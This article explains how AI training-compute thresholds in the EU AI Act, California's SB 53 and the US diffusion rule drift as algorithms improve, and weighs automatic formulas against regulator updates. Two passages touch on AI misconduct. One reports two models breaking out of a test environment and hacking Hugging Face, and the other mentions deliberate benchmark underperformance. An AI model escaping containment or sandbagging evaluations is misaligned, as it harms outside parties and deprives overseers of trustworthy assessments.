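# Updating AI compute thresholds as algorithms improve: automatic formulas, regulators' decisions and renegotiation between states

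## What compute thresholds do and why better algorithms weaken them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in a law or proposed treaty, above which the developer of an AI model takes on a legal duty, needs a licence or faces a ban. It applies to the computation used in training, which adjusts a model's parameters (its internal numbers) to fit a large body of data. Legislators in the European Union and several US states use these thresholds to separate the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, from the far more numerous ordinary ones. The two best-known thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 arithmetic operations. Both are fixed, but training methods keep improving, so developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability. A model trained a few years after a law passes may therefore fall below the threshold, even if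 an equally capable model would have exceeded the threshold when the law passed.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Nearly all of them are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. The total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, in which case the chip's performance would be the car's speed.

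In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate how much computation a single chip can do in a week. NVIDIA's A100, a processor widely used for AI in the early 2020s, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^25 operations takes about 53,000 chip-weeks, or roughly a thousand chips running for a year, and reaching 10^26 takes ten times as much. Actual training runs need more chips or more time, because chips rarely work at their rated speed.

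This way of counting starts from the hardware. There is another, which starts from the model, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discuss the strengths and limits of both. For most language models the second method comes down to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

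Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is almost four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. Outsiders can make this estimate because Meta published both inputs. Erben and colleagues found that, among developers of the newer models that reason at length before answering, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training.

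The formula covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from its main body of data. Whether to count later training is disputed. Heim and Koessler wanted to leave it out. In 2024 fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training, usually took about 1% of the compute of pre-training, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, so including it would have changed little. Legislators, however, chose to include it. A recital of the EU's AI Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data towards the total, and California's SB 53 (2025) counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Later developments have favoured the legislators' approach. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second *International AI Safety Report* that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after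 the initial training. Some of those techniques use extra computation when the model answers a question, which a count of training operations leaves out however broadly a legislator defines training.

### What the two numbers trigger

The EU's threshold is the lower one. Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It is therefore classified as a model with systemic risk, although the provider can argue that it poses no such risk. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

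President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the higher threshold. It required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations, whether under way or planned. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (its parameters after training) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. California's governor had already vetoed a state bill, SB 1047, that also had a compute threshold.

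The same threshold remains in state law. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one with broad training data and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Any developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when releasing it and must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heavier duties, which include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in October that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded the threshold.

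SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act have since copied its definition almost word for word. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), both acts take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois delays its risk-framework and audit duties until 2028. As of December 2026, the thresholds in force are the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26.

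### Why legislators chose compute

Arithmetic operations matter to legislators only because of scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between training compute and a model's loss, a measure of the error in its predictions. As compute increases, with data and parameters to match, the loss falls along a fairly smooth curve. Ability at practical tasks also rises, but much less smoothly. Smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and scores then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations of training compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, compute is a good guide to a model's general level but not to any particular skill.

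Training compute is a practical measure for regulators to use. A developer has to plan the chips and the running time, so it can estimate the total before training starts, and a regulator can attach duties to a model that does not yet exist. Regulators can evaluate capabilities only once the model exists and count users only after its release. Heim and Koessler also point out that a company renting out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning the customer's trade secrets. Since compute costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms almost automatically.

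California's SB 53 makes several of these advantages statutory criteria. It directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider how early a developer can know that the law will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Any replacement for a compute threshold would have to do reasonably well on the same points.

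Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, questioned in 2024 whether compute tracks risk well and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that such critics misunderstand what a threshold is for. In their view, it should be an initial filter that picks out models for regulators to examine, while closer tests decide what safeguards a model needs. This is a fair answer to the complaint that compute is a crude measure, because later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter has caught. It addresses obsolescence less well, because nobody is obliged to run those tests on a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, so the mistake tends to go uncorrected.

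### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

Heim and Koessler themselves accept that the link between a fixed number and a level of risk weakens over time. The cause is algorithmic progress, which reduces the training compute needed for a given capability. It comes from better model architectures, training procedures and use of data. It is usually given as a yearly factor, so progress of 3× a year means that a developer needs a third as much compute for the same capability after one year, and a ninth after two.

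Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data since some reference date. If methods have become three times as efficient since 2024, a run of 10^25 operations today has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 in 2024 terms. It should produce a model roughly as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^25 operations in 2024. Under a law that counts only raw operations, the run still counts as 10^25.

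Cheaper hardware is a separate matter from better algorithms, although arguments about thresholds often mention both. Hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, has risen for decades as chips have improved. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations costs $300 million and the price of computation then halves. The run now costs $150 million, so more companies can afford it, but it still takes 10^26 operations, yields the same model and falls under the threshold. Cheaper hardware can therefore increase the number of companies that cross the threshold, while better algorithms can let a company train an equally capable model with few enough operations to stay below it.

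Falling prices and algorithmic progress weaken different parts of the case for using compute. As prices fall, the same amount of compute costs less, so a fixed threshold that once covered only the richest laboratories gradually covers smaller firms too. The threshold exists to identify capable models, and algorithmic progress breaks the link between compute and capability.

### How quickly a fixed number drifts

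If a capability needs C₀ operations today and algorithmic progress divides that requirement by g each year, then after t years it needs C₀ / g^t. The requirement falls tenfold in log 10 / log g years, or about 2.1 years if g = 3. If a capability needed 10^26 operations when a legislature set its threshold at that level, then 2.1 years later a developer could build a model with that capability using 10^25 operations, a tenth of the compute that triggers the law.

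The result depends on how fast algorithms improve, which researchers disagree about. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites older estimates that better algorithms for language models were equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, about 2.5× a year, the tenfold fall would take longer, two and a half years. The difference hardly matters for a statute meant to last a decade, but it would matter much more for a formula that had to produce a new number every year.

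Meanwhile, the training compute of notable and frontier models grew 4 to 5× a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to the same article. Bengio and colleagues report that developers are still training larger models and have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, though growth may not have kept exactly to the earlier rate. The table below extends both trends from a threshold of 10^26, assuming the largest run was exactly that size when the law passed.

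| Years after the law passes | Operations needed for the original capability (progress of 3× a year) | Largest training run (growth of 4 to 5× a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4 to 5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 to 1.3 × 10^28 |

A fixed threshold loses its meaning as the compute needed for the capability it once marked falls below it and the compute used to train leading models rises far above it. After 2.1 years, the threshold is ten times the compute that the original capability requires, and the largest run uses 18 to 29 times the threshold. Multiplying the annual rates of algorithmic improvement and growth in training compute gives the growth in effective compute at the frontier, about 12 to 15× a year, which is much faster than either trend alone.

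A legislature has reason to lower the threshold if it wants it to keep marking a particular capability, or to raise it if it wants to reach only the leading developers. There are three main ways to change it. A formula fixed in advance can adjust the threshold automatically, in step with a published index of algorithmic progress or of the largest known training runs. A regulator can set a new number under powers granted by the legislature. The European Commission, for example, can do this by delegated act, a binding measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. If the threshold is part of an agreement between states, they can renegotiate it.

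## The case for a formula that moves the threshold automatically

An automatic formula changes the threshold on known dates unless somebody decides to stop it, whereas a fixed threshold changes only when somebody decides to change it. The legislature chooses the formula and the method for calculating its index once, and each later change to the threshold requires only arithmetic.

The clearest advantage of a formula is that it updates the threshold on time. Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to update its reporting conditions regularly but gave no method. Heim and Koessler thought officials should examine such a threshold at least every couple of months. No legislature works at that pace, and few ministries could take evidence, consult industry and publish a binding number six times a year. If algorithms improve 3× a year, a threshold that is six months out of date is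 already 1.7 times too high for the capability it is meant to mark.

A formula also avoids a political fight at each change. When a regulator proposes to lower a threshold, the companies it would newly cover know they will be affected, and they have the money and motive to resist. Legislators who adopt a formula settle the matter before anyone can tell which companies it will cover five years later. Opponents then need the votes to block an update, whereas a fixed number stays the same unless someone acts to change it. However, a formula is unlikely to have prevented the revocation of Executive Order 14110 or the veto of SB 1047.

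Developers can plan around a formula if they can predict its inputs. Erben and colleagues estimate that a typical training run lasts two to six months, and a company commits chips and money well before the run begins. If a statute fixes the yearly rate of change, the company can calculate the threshold for any future date, which it cannot do when a regulator may change the threshold at any time.

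Erben and colleagues nevertheless list planning uncertainty as a drawback of dynamic thresholds. They had in mind a threshold that follows the largest known training run, so a rival's announcement could change it while a developer is halfway through its own run. A legislature can remove most of that uncertainty by publishing each new threshold some months ahead and holding every run to the threshold in force on the day it started. Erben and colleagues similarly suggest that a regulator that sets thresholds itself publish non-binding ranges for future ones, projected from the growth of compute.

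### Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who had warned about superhuman AI for some twenty years, proposed an early version of the idea in TIME magazine in March 2023. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Yudkowsky (2023) replied in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, calling for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also proposed a ceiling on the compute anyone could use in training. Governments would "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He did not say how fast the ceiling should fall or who would calculate the rate.

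An efficiency-linked formula supplies the missing rate:

T(t) = T₀ / g^t

T₀ is the starting threshold, g is the yearly factor of algorithmic progress, and t is the number of years. The formula lowers the threshold exactly as fast as the compute needed for a given capability falls. Multiplying both sides by g^t gives T(t) × g^t = T₀, so a run at the threshold always has the same effective compute. If the threshold starts at 10^25 and g = 3, it falls to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two.

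A legislature can write g into the law as a constant or have officials measure it again at each update. A constant makes the threshold predictable, but wrong if progress speeds up or slows down. Measuring g again corrects the error but leaves developers with some uncertainty about future thresholds.

Erben and colleagues warn that a falling threshold could also cover systems that developers trained years earlier with poorer methods, so the law might need an extra condition about the date of development. Suppose a company trained a model with 5 × 10^24 operations in the starting year, which was half the threshold at the time. Two years later the same figure is four and a half times the new threshold, although the model is no more capable. The formula makes this fairly simple to fix because it gives a threshold for every date. The law can apply to each model the threshold for the date it was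 trained, which leaves the older model outside.

### Correcting each developer's own run

After Executive Order 14110, the idea also circulated in a milder form, as an efficiency-adjustable duty to report. In this variant the public number does not move. Officials estimate how much compute a developer using ordinary methods would need to reach a worrying level of capability, and they correct each developer's run for the efficiency of its own methods. A developer must report if

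e × C ≥ T₀

where C is the compute it used and e is its efficiency relative to the baseline. With T₀ at 10^26, a company using baseline methods reports at 10^26 operations. A company whose methods are four times as efficient reports at 2.5 × 10^25.

Correcting each run for its developer's own algorithmic gains would be more accurate than lowering a single public threshold, because developers do not all improve at the same rate. Suppose the index shows a threefold gain after one year, so the public threshold falls from 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^25 operations. A laboratory with a sixfold gain could train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and stay below the threshold, although its effective compute would be 1.2 × 10^26. A company still using last year's methods would have to report a run of 5 × 10^25, although its effective compute would be only half the original threshold. If each run were corrected,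 only the laboratory would have to report.

The correction removes much of what made compute attractive to regulators. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can establish its effective compute only by testing the model's performance, so the figure is not available before training. Outsiders need proprietary information to verify it, and publishing it could show competitors how far a company's algorithms have advanced. If the test is a set of benchmark tasks, a company can also make its model underperform on purpose. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised against regulating by effective compute for the time being, though they thought it could help companies decide internally when to run safety checks. A formula with one public number needs only an estimate for the whole field. It will misjudge individual developers by a factor of two or more, but developers know the number in advance and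 nobody has to hand over trade secrets to apply it.

### Following the largest training run

Heim and Koessler themselves describe a different automatic rule, in which the threshold depends on the highest-compute model at any given time. It could equal that model's compute or sit one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) below it. Erben and colleagues discuss the same version. As a formula it is:

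T(t) = k × C_max(t)

A frontier-linked formula sets the threshold at k × C_max, where C_max is the training compute of the largest known run and k is a fixed fraction, such as 0.1. It measures a model relative to its competitors, so the threshold rises whenever somebody trains a model with more compute than the previous largest run.

The main argument for an automatic formula is that it could keep the number of models a regulator must examine manageable. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, since a regulator can examine only so many. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models different thresholds would catch. They projected the total computation available for AI, with median growth of about 4.1× a year, and divided it among models of different sizes according to the pattern of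 2017 to 2023. Across a thousand simulations, the median forecast was that 165 models would exceed a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

Those figures exaggerate the contrast a little, because 165 is a running total and 14 to 16 is a yearly count. The medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, against 15 near the frontier. The count near the frontier is also steady partly because Kumar and Manning measured each model's size relative to the largest run and assumed that compute would be divided among those relative sizes as before, which more or less guarantees a constant count.

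The historical data used to check the forecast are better evidence. Between 2020 and 2023, the total number of models above 10^23 operations grew from 2 to 54. The number released each year within an order of magnitude of the largest run fluctuated a good deal but did not keep climbing, going from 7 to 19, then 16, then 11.

Kumar and Manning also sketch how a regulator could operate such a rule. At the start of each three-month period, it would record the size of the largest existing model. Any model trained during that period would fall under the rule if it was at least a tenth of that size. Fixing the reference size for three months protects developers from sudden changes within the period. A six-month training run would outlast the period, so the law would still have to state which day's threshold applies.

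Because C_max is the largest *known* run, companies can influence the threshold by what they disclose. A company whose main models each took 5 × 10^26 operations could announce an experimental run of 10^28, which with k = 0.1 would raise the threshold to 10^27 and exempt all its other models. A company could also keep its largest run secret to hold the threshold down and burden smaller rivals. Erben and colleagues raise this objection against dynamic thresholds, but also against regular reviews and continuous assessment by regulators, so it is a poor reason for preferring a regulator to a formula in general. However, a formula makes the reward for disclosure easier to calculate, and a regulator can discount an announcement that looks tactical. A frontier-linked law would therefore at least need to count only verified runs.

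Erben and colleagues think the most serious objection to a frontier link is that it may miss improvements in algorithms altogether. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, as a recent example. According to Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities*, the model's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. The final run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. DeepSeek-V3 performed strongly with about an eleventh of the chip time, yet its release would not have moved a frontier-linked threshold, because its training run was far smaller than the largest. The objection is sound, but it does not apply to an efficiency-linked formula, which is designed to register that kind of gain.

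### The two formulas from the same starting point

Suppose a law starts with a threshold of 10^25 operations when the largest known run is 10^26, so a formula that multiplies the largest run by k = 0.1 gives the same threshold. Algorithmic progress is 3× a year, and the largest run grows 4.5× a year, the middle of the 4 to 5× range.

| Years from the start | Efficiency-linked threshold | Largest known run | Frontier-linked threshold | Frontier-linked divided by efficiency-linked |
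|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^25 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 2.0 × 10^26 | about 180 |

The gap between the two thresholds grows by a factor of 3 × 4.5 = 13.5 each year, or about 180 over two years. Effective compute at the frontier grows at the same rate. Under the frontier-linked threshold, the effective compute a model can have without being covered therefore grows about 180-fold in two years, whereas the efficiency-linked threshold holds it constant.

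A training run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, would be above the threshold under either formula in the starting year. Two years later, a run of that size would be 34 times the efficiency-linked threshold but less than a fifth of the frontier-linked one. By then, the efficiency-linked law would cover runs as small as about 1/1,800 of the largest, and many more organisations could afford these smaller runs.

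Uncertainty about g matters much less than the choice of formula over such a period. With the slower estimate of 2.5× a year, the efficiency-linked threshold after two years would be 1.6 × 10^24, about 1.4 times the figure in the table, whereas the choice of formula changes the threshold by a factor of 180. A legislature therefore cannot adopt "automatic adjustment" and leave the formula to technical staff, because the formula determines whether the threshold rises or falls.

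The choice of formula is easier for a ban of the kind Yudkowsky wanted, because only a threshold linked to algorithmic efficiency would fall as algorithms improve. If nobody may train above the threshold, the largest known run stops growing, so a threshold linked to that run stops moving too. Developers could then use better algorithms to build steadily more capable models without breaking the law.

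### The American diffusion rule of January 2025

The United States has already written a partly automatic threshold into law. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule. The rule, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, extended those controls to model weights for the first time. BIS treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and chose 10^26 operations as the baseline, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

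The control covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, anyone exporting the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more needed a licence for every destination. BIS would normally grant it for 18 listed places, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and normally refuse it elsewhere. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were exempt because American export law does not cover published technology.

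A further exemption moved the threshold automatically. BIS did not control a closed model if training it had taken fewer operations than training the most advanced open-weight model. In effect, the threshold was 10^26 operations or the training compute of that open-weight model, whichever was higher. This is a frontier link with k = 1, except that only open-weight models count towards the frontier. The exemption makes sense because there is little point in stopping the export of a model when foreigners can download a better one.

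Under a similar clause, BIS controlled a closed model built on an open one only if the additional training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25% of the compute behind the most advanced open-weight model. A quarter of Llama 3.1 405B's compute is about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, so with that model as the reference, the fixed figure applied. The percentage would have applied instead once the leading open-weight model passed 10^26 operations, when the main threshold would also have begun to rise. Because both thresholds had fixed minimums, neither could fall below its starting value, however efficient algorithms became.

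Exporters had to work out the current threshold for themselves. ArentFox Schiff notes that they could rely on guidance from BIS, technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or a formal request for classification. Developers could also raise the threshold. The security conditions for approved data centres in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) expressly left people free to publish weights deliberately, so a developer who released a large enough model would have lifted the American control on every closed model trained with less compute.

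The link never took effect. BIS had given companies until 15 May 2025 to comply, and the Trump administration announced that month that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice of rescission and, later, a replacement. The episode shows that officials can draft a floating threshold in ordinary regulatory language, but it offers no evidence of how developers would have behaved under one.

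### Why a formula would still need an override

Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should be able to change even a dynamic threshold, because a formula tracks one quantity while a model's risk depends on several. Officials may learn that models of a certain size are more or less dangerous than they thought. The number of malicious users may grow, or defences such as computer security may improve. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the rate of algorithmic progress as only an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall to keep marking the same level of risk. A formula tied to efficiency lowers the threshold at that maximum rate every year, which will sometimes be too fast.

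An override brings back some of the political pressure that the formula was supposed to avoid, because companies facing an unwelcome update will ask the regulator to suspend it. The law could limit this pressure by requiring officials to publish their reasons and by letting each override lapse after a year, so that the formula resumes unless they make the case again. Erben and colleagues suggest an emergency procedure for unexpected breakthroughs and a minimum period between changes, both of which would fit alongside these rules.

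Erben and colleagues leaned towards continuous assessment by a dedicated regulatory body rather than recommending a formula. The body's staff could follow compute and efficiency together and respond to breakthroughs as they happened. They accepted that such a body would need substantial resources and that its decisions could surprise developers.

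## The case for leaving updates to a regulator: the EU delegated act

The best reason to prefer officials to a formula is that they can use evidence a formula leaves out. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident would not have shown up in an index of algorithmic progress or a list of the largest training runs. Officials could have taken it as a reason to lower the threshold, or concluded that the threshold was not the problem, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes this gap in its summary of reporting by the New York Times.

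Much of the relevant evidence is also confidential. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and request access to them. It can back these demands with fines of up to 3% of global turnover. The Office can use what it learns when it reviews the threshold, but nobody could put most of that information into a published index.

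A regulator can also respond if compute stops being a useful guide to capabilities. Erben and colleagues describe a scenario in which developers stop training larger base models and instead improve existing ones with further training that uses little compute, so capabilities rise while total compute hardly changes. A compute threshold would then fail at any level, and a formula would only keep changing the level. The Commission can add benchmarks and other indicators to the compute test.

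A formula can also use the wrong rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose legislators fix the rate at 3× a year and the true rate turns out to be 2×. After three years the formula has divided the threshold by 27, but the compute needed for the original capability has fallen only by a factor of 8, so the threshold is 3.4 times too low. Officials who reviewed the evidence each year could correct the error early, but they could also do so under a formula if they had to remeasure its rate.

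### What the Commission may change

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act gives this discretion to the Commission, which "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art" (European Commission, *Article 51*). The grounds for an amendment are technological developments, such as algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency. The legislators did not specify whether the number should go up or down. The power covers the thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2, although only paragraph 2 contains a number.

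"Shall" makes this a duty, but "when necessary" leaves the Commission to judge when it arises, and there is no deadline. That makes the duty hard to enforce. In 2015 Sweden won a case against the Commission for failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but there the legislature had set a deadline that the Commission missed. A government that sued over the compute threshold would first have to persuade the court that an update had become necessary.

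EU law also limits what legislators can delegate. Recital 173 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 173*, bases the Commission's power on Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Under that article, the Commission may supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law, and the legislature must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that provisions requiring political choices are essential and belong to the legislature. The Commission can replace 10^25 with another number, because Parliament and Council expressly provided for it, but it could not abolish the category of models with systemic risk.

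It is less clear whether the Commission could use a delegated act to adopt an automatic formula. A formula is arguably just a threshold that depends on the date. However, Parliament and Council could object only once, to the formula itself, and not to the thresholds it later produced. The words "when necessary" also suggest that the Commission should judge each change separately. The Commission has not tried to adopt a formula, so no court has ruled on the question.

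### How long one change takes

Under Article 97, the Commission holds the power for five years from 1 August 2024 and must report on its use at least nine months before the period ends. The power renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. Either institution can revoke the power at any time, though acts already in force remain valid.

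Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state. Once it adopts the act, Article 97 requires it to notify Parliament and the Council immediately and simultaneously. They have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Either can block the act, but neither can amend it. Under Article 290, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, including those absent, and the Council needs a qualified majority. If neither objects in time, the new threshold takes effect.

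The Act sets no time limit for drafting, so the first row of the table is an estimate. The estimate includes time for expert meetings and for the four weeks of public comment that the Commission normally offers on a draft.

| Stage | Quick case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence, drafting and consultation | 3 months | 6 months |
| Objection period | 3 months | 6 months |
| Total | about 6 months | about 12 months |

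The objection period ends early if Parliament and Council both tell the Commission that they will not object. Some other EU laws let an urgent delegated act apply immediately, subject to a later objection, but Article 97 has no such clause. The emergency procedure that Erben and colleagues suggest for sudden breakthroughs would therefore require a change in the law.

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a threshold that was right when officials began drafting would be 1.7 times too high after a six-month procedure and three times too high after a twelve-month one. The Commission can avoid this by setting the threshold for the date it takes effect, but it would then rely on a forecast of the same trends that a formula would use.

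A delegated act is not necessarily faster than ordinary legislation. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, on 19 November 2025 (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). It entered into force about eight months later, on 27 July 2026. That was unusually quick, because legislators wanted to postpone duties due to begin on 2 August. The original Act took more than three years from its proposal in 2021 to its publication in July 2024, according to the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). With a delegated act, the Commission at least doesn't have to win a majority for the new threshold or risk other disputes about the law being added to the negotiation.

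### Correcting individual cases

A wrong threshold does less harm if officials can make exceptions to it. Article 51(1) lets the Commission classify a model below 10^25 operations as one with systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of business users. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a provider ask for a reassessment six months after the decision, but only for reasons that have arisen since.

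Providers can also seek an exception for a model above the threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, and may argue in the notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. The Commission says in its 2025 guidelines that this argument should rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

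Timing makes this right awkward to use. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Act's recitals assume providers will know in advance that they will cross the threshold. A provider may therefore have to notify the Commission of a model before anyone can test it. Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider could compare the planned model's architecture or functions with those of existing models, though they accept that this argument would be difficult to make at that stage.

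Of the two exceptions, the one for harmless models above the threshold works better than the one for dangerous models below it. A company whose harmless model exceeds the threshold knows about the model, has the test results and has a financial reason to come forward. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the Commission or the scientific panel usually has to discover it. The provider must still notify the Commission if appropriate tests show that the model has high-impact capabilities, whatever its compute, but without the presumption somebody has to run those tests and decide that the results are high enough. Designation therefore helps most with well-known models such as DeepSeek-V3, whose performance outsiders can check, and is a weaker safeguard for models that developers use only internally.

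### Reviews twice a year and a standing body

Erben and colleagues compare three ways for the EU to keep its threshold current. The first is the dynamic threshold linked to the largest training runs. The second is a review at fixed intervals that includes consulting industry and technical experts. The third is ongoing assessment by a scientific panel or a dedicated office, which could act whenever the evidence justified it. They wrote the study as outside experts, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

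Fixed reviews give officials time to consider evidence about risk and about their own capacity. But companies know the dates and can time their training runs or announcements around them. If a breakthrough arrives just after a review closes, officials also have to wait six months for the next one, a long delay that ongoing assessment avoids.

Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer ongoing assessment, despite its cost and the risk of surprising developers, mainly because permanent staff would build up expertise. A permanent body would also make it easier to share information with other countries, they add. They ask whether the authority could pay for its own ablation studies, in which researchers remove one improvement at a time to measure how much it contributed.

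They nevertheless recommend that the enforcement authority formally review the threshold twice a year with technical experts. Officials would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much more capable recent models are, and the evidence of algorithmic progress. The two recommendations are compatible if the standing office does the monitoring and can call an extra review when something unexpected happens.

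Six-monthly reviews do not fit well with the Article 97 procedure. If each change takes 6 to 12 months, officials would begin the next review before the last change had taken effect, or just as it did. Erben and colleagues calculate that a threshold meant to keep up with frontier models for six months must allow for a doubling of training compute. If the procedure adds a year, the forecast has to cover eighteen months, during which the largest runs would grow more than ninefold at 4.5× a year. A regulator could instead review the evidence twice a year and change the threshold only when it was clearly wrong, say by a factor of three or more.

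### What the Commission has done so far

As of December 2026 the threshold is still 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act to change it or published a draft of one. It has been considering the question for at least a year and a half.

In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on the duties of general-purpose model providers, with an annex on training compute and a section on the guidelines' own review and update (European Commission, 2025). The Commission called training compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable measure at present, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft notes. The guidelines could not change the 10^25 figure, which is in the Act, but they introduced a lower figure of 10^23 operations as a rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission can revise the lower figure by publishing new guidelines, without asking Parliament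 or Council, but that figure does not bind the courts.

The same month, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on 18 September, at a meeting of the European AI Board, about its plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital law. The meeting then moved to 24 October, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back*.

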